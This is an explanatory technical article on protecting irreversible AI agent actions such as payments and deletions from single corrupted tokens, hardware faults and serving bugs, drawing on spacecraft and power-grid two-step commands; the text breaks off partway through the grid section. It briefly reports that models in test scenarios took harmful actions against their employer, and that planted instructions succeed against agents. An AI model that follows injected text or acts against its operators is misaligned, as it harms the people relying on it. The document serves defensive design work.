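# Making irreversible AI agent actions robust to single corrupted tokens or outputs

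## How one token can trigger an irreversible action

An AI agent is a language model that acts on outside systems through software tools. Companies use agents to pay invoices, delete files, change customer records and release new versions of programs. For each action, the agent produces a short piece of text, which ordinary software reads and carries out. That software often cannot tell a mistaken command from an intended one, and some commands cannot be undone, such as one that deletes a database with no backup or makes a payment that has since settled.

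Making irreversible actions robust means encoding and confirming them so that no single error can trigger one. Engineers worked on this problem in spacecraft, power grids and nuclear weapons long before language models existed, and many of their solutions add a second step or check. A second check is most useful when it is independent, meaning that an error in the first check doesn't make an error in the second more likely.

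### From probabilities to an executed command

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z_w / T) / Σ_v exp(z_v / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then samples one token, meaning it draws the token at random according to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model computes the next scores from the lengthened text.

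Suppose an agent has read an invoice and is about to output its decision, with a probability of 0.9999 on "reject" and 0.0001 on "approve". At a temperature of 1, it will output "approve" for about one in ten thousand such invoices. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between the two probabilities, which reduces the rate to about one in a hundred million. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would never output "approve" here. Neither setting helps if the model's scores for the tokens are wrong.

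The sampled tokens form a tool call, structured text in which the model names a tool and its arguments. A payment might read `{"tool": "pay", "account": "40718325", "amount": "1250.00"}`. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works* in Anthropic's developer documentation. The developer's application extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model, which may then ask for another. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, call the program between the model and its tools an interpreter and stress that it is regular, deterministic software. Chance therefore enters when the model generates the text, and the interpreter handles a given text the same way every time.

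A parser reads the text, and some parsers are stricter than others. One parser in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, tries to decode the arguments as JSON, the usual format for structured data. If decoding fails, it logs the error and passes on the raw text as the arguments, so only later software can refuse the call. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, a single reserved token marks a tool call as complete, according to users on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, who cited OpenAI's documentation.

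The last stage is the receiver, the software or device that checks the command and carries it out. Its checks are limited because, in many commands, a single token separates two valid instructions. "Approve" and "reject" are both legal values. Changing one digit of an account number can produce somebody else's account number. Dropping the decimal point from 1250.00 gives 125000, a hundred times the amount. A deployment command that names "production", the live system, has the same form as one that names "staging", the rehearsal copy. Constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only tokens that keep its output valid under a given format, prevents malformed calls but doesn't prevent any of these errors.

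The decisive token may also come well before the tool call. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such tokens in the output of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They took one answer to a question, replaced each token in turn with others the model had considered likely, and had the model finish the text many times from each replacement. Most replacements should change only the wording, but at some positions the distribution of final answers shifted abruptly. In one question about an actress, the correct name was the most likely answer until the 34th token, after which nearly all continuations ended in the same wrong name. Some of these shifts occurred at punctuation marks and spaces.

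*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives similar examples from a small Llama model doing school arithmetic. In one, the model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count, while a continuation with the word "invited" included the host and reached the right answer. The paper's three examples were chosen as illustrations and come from a weak model, so they don't show how often a frontier agent forks in this way. They show why inspecting the final word of a decision may reveal little. By the time the model writes "approve", the earlier text may have made that word almost certain, and the model's reported confidence will be high whichever branch the model took.

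### Corrupted output, injected text and wrong decisions

A harmful tool call can come about in three ways, and a defence against one may be useless against another.

Corrupted output is output that differs from what the model would normally have produced, such as the unlucky draw of "approve". Software bugs can also cause it. InfoQ (2025) reported that misconfigured servers corrupted some of the output of Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. Hardware faults are another cause, since a stray particle or an ageing chip can flip a bit in memory. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes how one flipped bit can spread through a model's computation and change its answer. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) notes that an error at one step can grow over the following ones because each token depends on those before it.

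Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, traced such faults through to the agent's actions. Using three open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight (one of the stored numbers that make up the model) and let the agent work through a task. They collected 6,814 executions, including fault-free runs for comparison. Much of the damage was easy to see. Some agents repeated a single token until they hit the length limit, and others produced malformed calls, which they later corrected in 3.3% to 25.9% of cases, depending on the model. These failures waste time and computing power, but a strict receiver, which rejects malformed calls, will not act on them. The more dangerous faults left the agent fluent and its calls valid, but the calls contained a wrong number or an unjustified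 change to a transaction. Rubey and colleagues give examples of these faults but no overall rate.

Injected text is text that an outsider plants in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act. The model follows the planted instruction without malfunctioning, and may well write a confirmation too if the procedure calls for one, so a device for detecting corruption would not stop the attack. Rubey and colleagues also ran AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions of this kind, without hardware faults. In the fault-free runs they compared, the attacks succeeded in 32.7% of runs for Qwen3.6-27B, 2.6% for the later Qwen3.8-27B and 51.3% for IBM's Granite4.1-30B.

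The remaining case is a wrong decision, where the model chooses a harmful action consistently across many tokens without any corruption. In test scenarios that tempt a model to act against its employer's interests, Qwen3.6-27B took the harmful action in a third of its fault-free runs. If asked again, such a model will probably give the same answer and the same reasons.

Repetition and redundant encoding help against corrupted output, because a random error is unlikely to recur in the same form. Defending against injected text requires control over which material may influence an action. Guarding against a wrong decision requires either a judge other than the model or a limit on what the model is authorized to do. The threats can be hard to tell apart. Adam and colleagues observe that a wrong argument may come from confusion or from an attack, and the receiver sees the same call either way.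 One threat can also make another worse. Rubey and colleagues took a model with a single corrupted weight that had let an attack through and ran it on all of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded in 43% of cases, up from 31%, while the model did its ordinary tasks as well as before.

### Degrees of reversibility

An irreversible action is one whose effect nobody can undo at acceptable cost. The phrase "at acceptable cost" matters, because reversibility comes in degrees. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, a system that screens tool calls before they run, sort actions into five tiers:

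| Tier | What recovery looks like | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | reversible |
| 2 | Recovery works only while some condition holds | reversible |
| 3 | Another action makes up for the effect, at a loss such as a cancellation fee | compensable |
| 4 | The action uses something up for good | irreversible |
| 5 | The effect passes outside the system | irreversible |

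Each step in a recovery plan gets a score between 0 and 1, with 0 for the bottom two tiers, and the plan gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. One irreversible step therefore makes the whole plan irreversible, even if the agent could easily undo the others. People write the classification for each tool by hand, so it can be inspected, but it is only as reliable as their judgment.

Blocking every call that scores badly can make agents worse at their tasks. Kang and colleagues tried a version of the gate that refused any call scoring below 0.80, using six models and simulated customer-service tasks. It raised the average task score for four of the six models on airline bookings but lowered it for five of the six in retail, and the stronger models mostly did worse with it. Task scores do not measure harm prevented, so these results are better evidence of how the gate affects ordinary work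 than of how well it protects users. Customers sometimes want actions that can't be undone, such as cancelling an order that nobody can restore. An agent that refuses every such request is not much use, so the gate needs some way to let irreversible actions through.

Irreversible actions seem to be a small part of what agents do. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls sampled from its customers' traffic appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call in isolation, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were simulated. The share may also have changed since the sample was taken, when software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. Still, if the true figure is near 1%, a check too burdensome to run on every call may be practical for the few that need it.

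### Distance between codes

The oldest defence against corruption is to give different commands codes that cannot easily turn into one another. The Hamming distance between two codes of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. Programs commonly represent true as 1 and false as 0, which differ in one bit, so a single flipped bit turns a refusal into a permission. If any two valid codes differ in at least *d* positions, an error that changes up to *d* − 1 positions cannot produce another valid code, so the receiver can detect the corrupted code and reject it.

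OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, uses such codes throughout. The smallest example is a four-bit pair in OpenTitan's *multibits.h*, with 0110 for true and 1001 for false. All four positions differ, and no combination of one, two or three flips leads from one to the other. For more sensitive code the developers wrote a "hardened boolean", which OpenTitan's *hardened.h* offers as a replacement for the ordinary true and false. Its values, which appear in OpenTitan's *Software APIs*, are 0x739 for true and 0x1d4 for false in hexadecimal notation:

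- true: 11100111001
- false: 00111010100

The two hardened values differ in 8 of 11 bits, so the receiver can detect any error of up to seven bits. Only two of the 2,048 possible 11-bit patterns are valid, and a random pattern would read as "true" once in 2,048 times. The developers also chose values that are not exact opposites. A fault that inverted every bit would turn 0110 into 1001, but it would turn either hardened value into an invalid pattern.

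The method also works for more than two values. MIT slides on secure hardware include OpenTitan's codes for three stages in a chip's life, including an unlocked test state and normal production. Any two of these 32-bit codes differ in at least 13 bits.

Detecting an error helps only if the receiver then does something safe. The engineer Pirmin Vogel's change to the chip's encryption unit, titled *Use sparse encodings for FSMs, trigger alert for invalid states*, gave the unit's internal states codes that differ from one another by at least three bits. If the unit enters a state with no valid code, it raises an alert and stops working until someone resets it.

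OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines* include two warnings that also apply to AI agents. First, if a design combines several checks into a single yes-or-no bit before unlocking something, an attacker can bypass the checks by flipping that bit. An agent's confirmation procedure has the same weakness if it ends in one variable called "approved". Second, error-detecting codes catch accidental errors but do not prevent forgery, because anyone who knows the valid code can send it, including an agent acting on injected text.

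The same trick may give an agent little protection when applied to words. "Approve" and "reject" are one token apart, so a designer might instead require eight unrelated words to approve a payment and eight different ones to refuse it. That would give a distance of eight against noise that strikes each word separately, but a language model's errors are unlikely to be independent in this way. Bigelow and colleagues point out that the last tokens of an answer are largely determined by the ones before, so once the first word of the approval phrase is in the text, the model will tend to complete the phrase. A single error in the first word may therefore produce all eight.

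### What a second check is worth

The effect of that dependence is easy to calculate. The rates here are illustrative and do not come from measurements. Suppose that an agent issues a wrong irreversible call once in a million times, and that it makes ten million irreversible calls. (If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, that corresponds to 1.25 billion tool calls of all kinds.) The expected number of accidents is

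10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

A second check could miss one in a million wrong calls, for reasons unrelated to the first error. Harm would then require both failures, so the rate would be 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. Ten million calls would produce 0.00001 accidents on average.

Suppose instead that a tenth of the errors have a cause that also defeats the second check. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and analysts at Sandia National Laboratories had to deal with the same kind of dependence in nuclear weapon safety. With *p* for the error rate and *β* for the shared fraction, the combined rate is

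p × (β + (1 − β) × p) = 10⁻⁶ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

The second check has made the system ten times safer, where independence would have made it a million times safer.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Combined error rate | Expected accidents in ten million calls |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 10¹² | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10⁹ | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10⁸ | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10⁷ | 1 |
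| all | 1 in 10⁶ | 10 |

In every row but the first, shared errors account for almost all of the risk, so it is more useful to reduce the shared fraction than to improve or add checks. Making the second check a thousand times more accurate against unrelated errors would not visibly change those rows. A third check would not help either if the same cause makes it fail. Each extra check also adds false alarms, because a legitimate payment has to pass all of them.

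That fraction could be large for a language model asked to confirm its own action, because the second answer comes from the same weights and usually from the same text, including anything an attacker has planted there. Rubey and colleagues injected hardware faults that stayed in the model for the whole run, so every later step used the same damaged weight, and a confirmation from that model would have used it too.

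## Wrong tokens from a working model: Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

A working language model can still output wrong tokens if the software or hardware running it is faulty. The best-documented case is a series of three faults that affected Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how each arose. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, and sells access through its own interface, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each type of chip needs its own optimized software, and two of the three faults arose in the software for TPUs.

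### Three faults in six weeks

On 5 August, some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The fault was much rarer on other platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

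The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. If an agent had asked Sonnet 4 to confirm a payment in a follow-up message, the confirmation would probably have come from the wrong server too. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished deploying the fix to all platforms on 18 September.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A time-saving optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever belong in the context. Some people who wrote in English received answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some of Claude's code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. Anthropic does not report what share of requests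 was affected. A system that strictly checks the format of its input would reject an account number containing a Thai character but accept one with a wrong digit.

The third fault was in the step that selects the token. Claude's software uses top-p sampling. It ranks the tokens by probability, keeps them from the top down until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of those. Because a large model occupies dozens of chips, ranking the tokens requires the chips to exchange data. To save time, the software found the most probable tokens with a method called approximate top-k, whose errors should have affected only the least probable ones.

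In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished when the temperature was zero. The model computed its probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore disagree, and the token dropped out. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), they deployed new sampling code that dealt with the precision problem and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in approximate top-k, which returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together).

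This kind of fault could be dangerous for the invoice agent described earlier, which is almost certain to choose "reject". If "reject" drops out of the candidates, "approve" is the most probable token left. Greedy decoding would then choose "approve" even though the model's scores were correct, and lowering the temperature would not help.

Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), this lasted almost two weeks. The bug probably also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The engineers withdrew the new code from all three models between 4 and 12 September, although they could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4. They then switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, which was slightly less efficient.

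### Why the faults were hard to find

The routing error lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix. The company's usual tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Such recovery helps in a conversation, but it comes too late if an agent has already made a payment.

The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like a random decline in quality. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change to load balancing. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work in one request and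 fail in the next.

Some of the difficulty may have been avoidable. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, pointed out that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its results, whereas a proper unit test would run automatically and flag a failure. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

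Complaints about quality don't reliably indicate corrupted output. When users complained about Claude Code again in spring 2026, Anthropic traced the problem to three product changes. The systems that run the model were unaffected, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

### Unlucky draws

Sampling can produce a wrong token even when every part of the system is working. Top-p sampling prevents the rarest of these errors. With a threshold of 0.999, a model that gives "reject" a probability of 0.9999 can only output "reject", because that token reaches the threshold by itself. If the model gives "reject" 0.98 and "approve" 0.02, both tokens remain available and the agent will approve one such invoice in fifty. Nobody seems to have published how often this happens in agents' tool calls.

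*Forking Paths* showed that single tokens can redirect an answer. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) tests whether removing such a token repairs the damage. The researchers looked for points in mathematical solutions where the chance of reaching the right answer suddenly dropped. They took wrong solutions and had the model continue from the first such point, either keeping the token or removing it. Removing it restored much of the model's success. Models sometimes recover on their own. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, solved a competition problem despite two such drops, after writing "But wait" and correcting its reasoning.

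*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) proposes switching to greedy decoding when the model's highest token probability falls below a threshold. Sampling at those steps adds little variety and makes errors more likely. Variety has no obvious value in a payment command, so a developer could reasonably go further and decode the whole tool call greedily.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Greedy decoding does not guarantee the same output every time. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server.

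Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies this as the main reason answers vary at temperature zero. The lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight as "New York City".

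Both statements are true, and rounding normally changes the choice only when two tokens are almost equally probable. It would not turn a "reject" with probability 0.9999 into an "approve", but it could change a close choice earlier in the reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy. Changing the number or version of GPUs can have the same effect as changing the batch size.

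Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, has adopted the approach, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

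A system that always gives the same output for the same input can still be wrong, and asking it the same question twice on the same machine will usually repeat any mistake. But its consistency lets an operator rerun a call on a second machine of the same type, with the same software, and treat any difference as a sign of a fault.

### Silent hardware errors

Chips sometimes miscalculate without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, far above the one per million it gives for traditional bit flips. These figures count devices, so they don't show how many tokens go wrong. Lockwood's *Silent data corruption* cites six silent corruptions that Meta recorded in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or one per 144,000 GPU-days. At that rate, a single GPU would run for nearly 400 years between events,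 while a company with 100,000 GPUs would have one every day and a half. The count comes from training and includes only the corruptions that Meta noticed.

To find out how such errors affect a model's output, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in GPU instructions while six small language models were running. A single flip caused a crash or changed the output in 21.7% of runs on average. Crashes are safer than changed outputs because a crashed model issues no command. Flips in the lower bits crashed about 17% of runs and silently changed the output in fewer than 1%, whereas flips in the highest bit of the exponent, which sets the size of a number, silently changed up to 24.2% of outputs. In one run, such a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

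At low error rates, corrupted text tends to look normal. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* found that at the lowest rates tested, most corrupted answers were grammatical but contained faulty reasoning. Garbled tokens dominated only at higher rates. The change was abrupt in programming tasks, where every corrupted answer was garbled above a rate of 10⁻⁹. The paper gives typical rates of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for error-corrected memory in data centres and 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for hardware exposed to radiation. A model with eight billion 16-bit weights contains 128 billion bits, so the data-centre rates correspond to 0.1 to 1.3 wrong bits in the entire model if the rate is the fraction of bits that are wrong, as in the paper's experiments.

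These results may not carry over directly to the largest models, because Chai and colleagues found that larger models were less vulnerable overall than smaller ones of the same design. Real faults may also be more complex than the simulated ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's individual logic gates and found that most of the bit-flip errors changed more than one bit.

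### Faults that also reach the confirmation

A fault can also corrupt a confirmation if it lasts long enough. *Not All Errors Are Equal* compares bit flips during a calculation, which affect one pass through the model, with bit flips in stored weights, which affect every later pass. On a programming test, three models averaged 42.4% without faults. When a fault occurred while the model was reading the prompt, the average fell to 40.2% for flips during a calculation and 38.2% for flips in stored weights.

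Huang, Di and Li also tried a very small confirmation, in which the model generated the first token of its answer twice and started again if the two copies differed. This caught 82.2% of the calculation faults that led to worse answers and lengthened the wait for the first token by only 3.37%. Most of the faults it missed had damaged the cache, where the model stores the results of reading the prompt. Both copies relied on that cache, so they could match and still be wrong. The check makes uncaught harmful faults five to six times rarer, a modest gain of the kind the earlier common-cause calculation would predict.

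| Fault | How long it lasts | Would a confirmation from the same server share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw | One token | Not directly, but the model may rely on the text that followed |
| Rounding that varies with batch size | Changes with the load on the server | Not necessarily |
| Bit flip in a calculation | One pass through the model | Yes, if it damaged a cache that the confirmation reuses |
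| Bit flip in a stored weight | Until the server reloads the weights | Yes |
| Defective chip | Until someone finds and removes it | Often, though some defects appear only with certain data or temperatures |
| Routing error | Until engineers correct the routing | Probably, if follow-up messages go to the same server |
| Wrong configuration or compiler bug | Until engineers reverse the change | Often, and other servers with the same software may share it |

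A defective chip can remain in service for some time before anyone finds it. One of Meta's testing programs takes 45 to 60 days to cover all the company's machines. Another takes only days, but tests must be repeated because some chips develop faults after months of use. Until engineers find the faulty machine, its errors can affect thousands of users.

Sending the confirmation to a different server would help against a defective chip or a damaged weight. It would have been less useful against Anthropic's configuration error, which could affect other TPU servers in the same way. Neither the configuration error nor the compiler bug affected Bedrock or Vertex AI, so a confirmation through either platform would have avoided both faults. It would still have come from the same model, with the same judgment and vulnerability to injected text.

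Nobody seems to have publicly traced an irreversible agent action to a corrupted token. Anthropic's postmortem mentions no such case, and the fault-injection studies measured errors that the researchers had deliberately caused. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a payment with one wrong digit looks the same in a log whether the cause was a faulty chip, an unlucky sampling draw or a mistake in the model's reasoning. Running the request again may not identify the cause, because the output can change with the load on the server.

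## Two-step commands in spacecraft and power grids

In the summer of 1988, the Soviet Union launched Phobos 1, an uncrewed probe bound for Mars and its moon Phobos. According to NASA's *Beyond Earth* (2018), controllers meant to send a routine command on 29 August to switch on a gamma-ray spectrometer, but the command they sent turned off the system that kept the probe correctly oriented. Its solar panels turned away from the Sun and it began to lose power. The probe was silent at the next scheduled contact, on 2 September, and on 3 November the controllers gave up trying to reach it.

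### How one character disabled Phobos 1

The dangerous command was part of a program for testing the orientation system on the ground. The program ended by switching that system off. Engineers had stored it in read-only memory and, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *The Fobos mission*, ran out of time to remove it before launch. The flight software also had little protection against fatal commands, so the probe could still run the test during its flight to Mars.

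Accounts differ on what was wrong with the character. Roald Sagdeev, who headed the Soviet Space Research Institute, said that a controller had left out one letter in a message of 20 to 30 pages, but the news report that quoted him, reprinted in the RISKS Digest (1988), opens by calling the letter incorrect. RussianSpaceWeb describes a missing digit, and other accounts a missing hyphen. *Beyond Earth* mentions only a "programming error".

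The accounts also differ on the check that should have caught the mistake. RussianSpaceWeb reports that the rules required a ground test of the commands, which nobody ran because the prototype was out of operation. In another version, a technician sent the message while the computer that proofread commands was broken. Sagdeev said that a computer failure had let the error through. These may describe one missing check or two, but in each version a check that should have been in place was not working that day.

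Control of the probe was moving from Crimea to a new centre near Moscow at the time, and Sagdeev said the controllers had underestimated how hard the new environment would be. The man who made the mistake helped find it, and his superiors kept him off the Phobos 2 shifts. The design researcher Donald Norman objected to blaming the operator. He argued that if radio noise had changed the character, everyone would have faulted the designers for leaving out an error-detecting code. He thought designers should expect operators' slips in the same way.

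Computer scientist Jack Goldberg, commenting on the case in the RISKS Digest, said one reason such checks fail is that errors are rare, so the mechanisms that detect them get little exercise and tend to contain more bugs than the rest of a system. An agent's confirmation step could have the same problem if it almost never receives an action it should refuse.

Phobos 1 might have survived if switching off its orientation system had required a separate preparing command from the ground, because one missing character would probably not have produced both commands. Including the preparing command in the stored test program would not have helped, because the same missing character would have started the program, which would have issued both commands.

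### NASA's rules for hazardous commands

NASA now has rules against this kind of accident. NASA's *Safety-Critical Software Design Requirements* lists twelve requirements, and three of them bear directly on single errors:

- No single software event or action may initiate an identified hazard.
- An operator who overrides a software function must take at least two independent actions.
- The software must reject commands that arrive out of sequence if executing them in that order could cause a hazard.

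An earlier version applied only to safety-critical software. NASA later extended it to mission-critical software, which would include the software that controls an uncrewed probe's orientation.

To be independent under the guidance, two actions should use different input mechanisms, such as a touchscreen and a physical button, or different software contexts, such as separate windows. Two clicks on the same spot would not qualify. By that standard, two tool calls that a language model writes one after the other are hardly independent.

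Under NASA's *Hazardous Commands*, a command needs special treatment if it could lead to a serious hazard when executed by accident, out of order or incorrectly, or if it removes a protection against such a hazard. A preparing command is therefore hazardous in its own right, even though nothing visible happens when the system accepts it.

Before executing such a command, the software should check that the system is in the right mode and configuration and that the parameters are within range. If a condition fails, it should reject the command and alert the people or software in charge. Notes to an older version of NASA's requirements add that software must block a command when the system is in the wrong mode. On Phobos 1, such a check could have refused a ground test because the probe was in flight, even with the typing error and without a second message.

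The software should also report whether it executed the command and, if not, why. It should show the state of each safeguard as well. Without those reports, an operator may assume a safeguard is in place long after it has failed.

### Arm and fire

Spacecraft use small explosive charges to separate rocket stages, open valves and cut bolts. None of these actions can be reversed, and some can kill the crew if they happen at the wrong moment. The usual protection is to split the command into "arm", which brings power to the firing circuit, and "fire", which lets the current through to the charge.

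NASA's *Including Key Design Features in Safety-Critical Pyrotechnic Firing Circuits*, a bulletin from 2023, shows a circuit with three electronic switches, which engineers call inhibits because each blocks the current while it is open. The firing sequence runs as follows:

1. All three inhibits are open, and the part of the circuit near the charge has no power.
2. Shortly before firing, the controller sends the arm command, which closes the first inhibit.
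3. A monitor reports that the circuit is armed, which warns everyone that firing may be imminent.
4. The controller sends two separate fire commands, one for the inhibit on each side of the charge.
5. Current flows through all three closed inhibits and sets off the charge.

With three inhibits in a row, any two can fail without firing the charge. NASA wants this protection on crewed missions wherever an accidental firing could kill the crew. The bulletin also calls for a wide margin against electrical noise, which on the firing lines must stay 16.5 decibels, or a factor of about 45 in power, below the level at which the charge might go off.

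The order of the inhibits matters as well as their number. In some recent programmes, the first inhibit was in the ground equipment, or software controlled it while the circuit stayed powered up to the final inhibits. Such a circuit is effectively always armed. It still has fire commands, but it has lost the protection of the arm step and the warning that step provides. An agent with permanent permission to make payments is similar, because any approval it once received is not a check on the payment it is about to make.

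Monitoring can reveal that one of two inhibits has failed closed and no longer blocks current. This failure has no immediate effect because the other inhibit still works, a state that NASA calls "safe but silent" in a companion bulletin. If no monitor reports the failure, the crew will fly with one protection while believing they have two, and a failure of the remaining inhibit will fire the charge.

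The companion bulletin covers flight termination systems, which blow up a rocket that has gone off course. Range-safety engineers had designed the commercial versions for uncrewed rockets, where the main concern was that the charge would fail to fire. Installing a second complete system reduces that risk, but it doesn't prevent accidental firing, because either system alone can destroy the rocket. Each system therefore needs its own internal inhibits against accidental firing.

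A small calculation shows how the two goals conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that each inhibit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck closed and the same chance of being stuck open, and that these failures are independent.

| Design | Chance that no inhibit blocks an accidental firing | Chance of failing to fire on command |
|---|---|---|
| One inhibit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three inhibits in a row | 1 in a billion | about 3 in 1,000 |
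| Two complete systems, each with three inhibits | about 2 in a billion | about 9 in a million |

Requiring more steps in sequence makes accidental actions rarer but failures to act more common. A second route to the same action has the opposite effect, so if software lets an agent retry a refused payment through another tool, each route needs its own protection.

The billion in the table assumes that the three inhibits fail independently, but a power surge or a bug in shared control logic could close all three together. NASA addresses this by putting the arming system and the power in separate "fault containment regions", with electrical and physical isolation between them, and by isolating the two fire inhibits and their control logic from each other. Nuclear weapon designers went further and made the arming signals unlikely to arise by accident.

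### Correcting a command or rejecting it

Commands to a spacecraft also have to survive a noisy radio link. Many missions use a BCH code standardized by the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on common formats. The sender divides the command data into 56-bit blocks. To each block it adds 7 check bits computed from the data, then a filler bit to bring the total to 64.

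Any two valid 63-bit blocks differ in at least four bits, so a receiver that rejects every invalid block catches any error of up to three bits. The receiver can instead correct single-bit errors by changing an invalid block to the valid one that differs by one bit, while still rejecting blocks with two wrong bits.

Correction is riskier than rejection when three bits are wrong, because a rejecting receiver would catch every such error. The damaged block is usually one bit away from a different valid block, so a correcting receiver changes it to that block and ends up with wrong data and no sign of an error. This happens in 39,060 of the 39,711 ways to flip three bits out of 63, or 98%.

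If noise flips one bit in 100,000 at random, the chance of a particular three-bit error is about (10⁻⁵)³. Multiplying that by 39,060 gives the rate at which a correcting receiver accepts a wrong block. A rejecting receiver accepts a wrong block only when errors turn one valid block into another, and the most likely errors of this kind are 9,765 four-bit patterns.

| Receiver | Blocks it rejects | Wrong blocks it accepts |
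|---|---|---|
| Rejects every error | about 1 in 1,600 | about 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| Corrects single errors | about 1 in 5 million | about 4 in 10¹¹ |

Correction reduces rejected blocks by a factor of about 3,000 but lets through 400,000 times as many wrong ones. Both error rates are tiny in this calculation, and missions can add a further 16-bit check on the whole message. But noise often comes in bursts, which makes multiple errors more likely than the calculation assumes. A mission might reasonably choose correction when resending a command takes hours and rejection when a wrong command could destroy the spacecraft.

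Software that repairs malformed tool calls makes the same trade-off. Adding a missing bracket to an agent's payment request may avoid a retry, but the repair is a guess about what the model was going to write. For an irreversible action, it is safer to reject the request and ask for a new one.

The command sent to Phobos 1 was already wrong before it was encoded for transmission. No error-checking code on the radio link would have saved the spacecraft, because the check bits would have protected the wrong command.

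### Select before operate

Power grids use a two-step command for equipment such as circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect lines. A control centre may be hundreds of kilometres from the substation, and opening the wrong breaker can black out a district or endanger a repair crew. Two widely used standards, DNP3 and IEC 61850, offer the two-step command under the name select-before-operate.

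In DNP3, which is common in North America, opening a breaker this way takes two exchanges:

1. The control centre sends a "select" message that names the breaker and describes the operation.
2. The device at the substation checks that it can perform the operation and starts a timer. Nothing moves yet.
3. The device sends the request back with a status code. The control centre compares this echo with what it sent.
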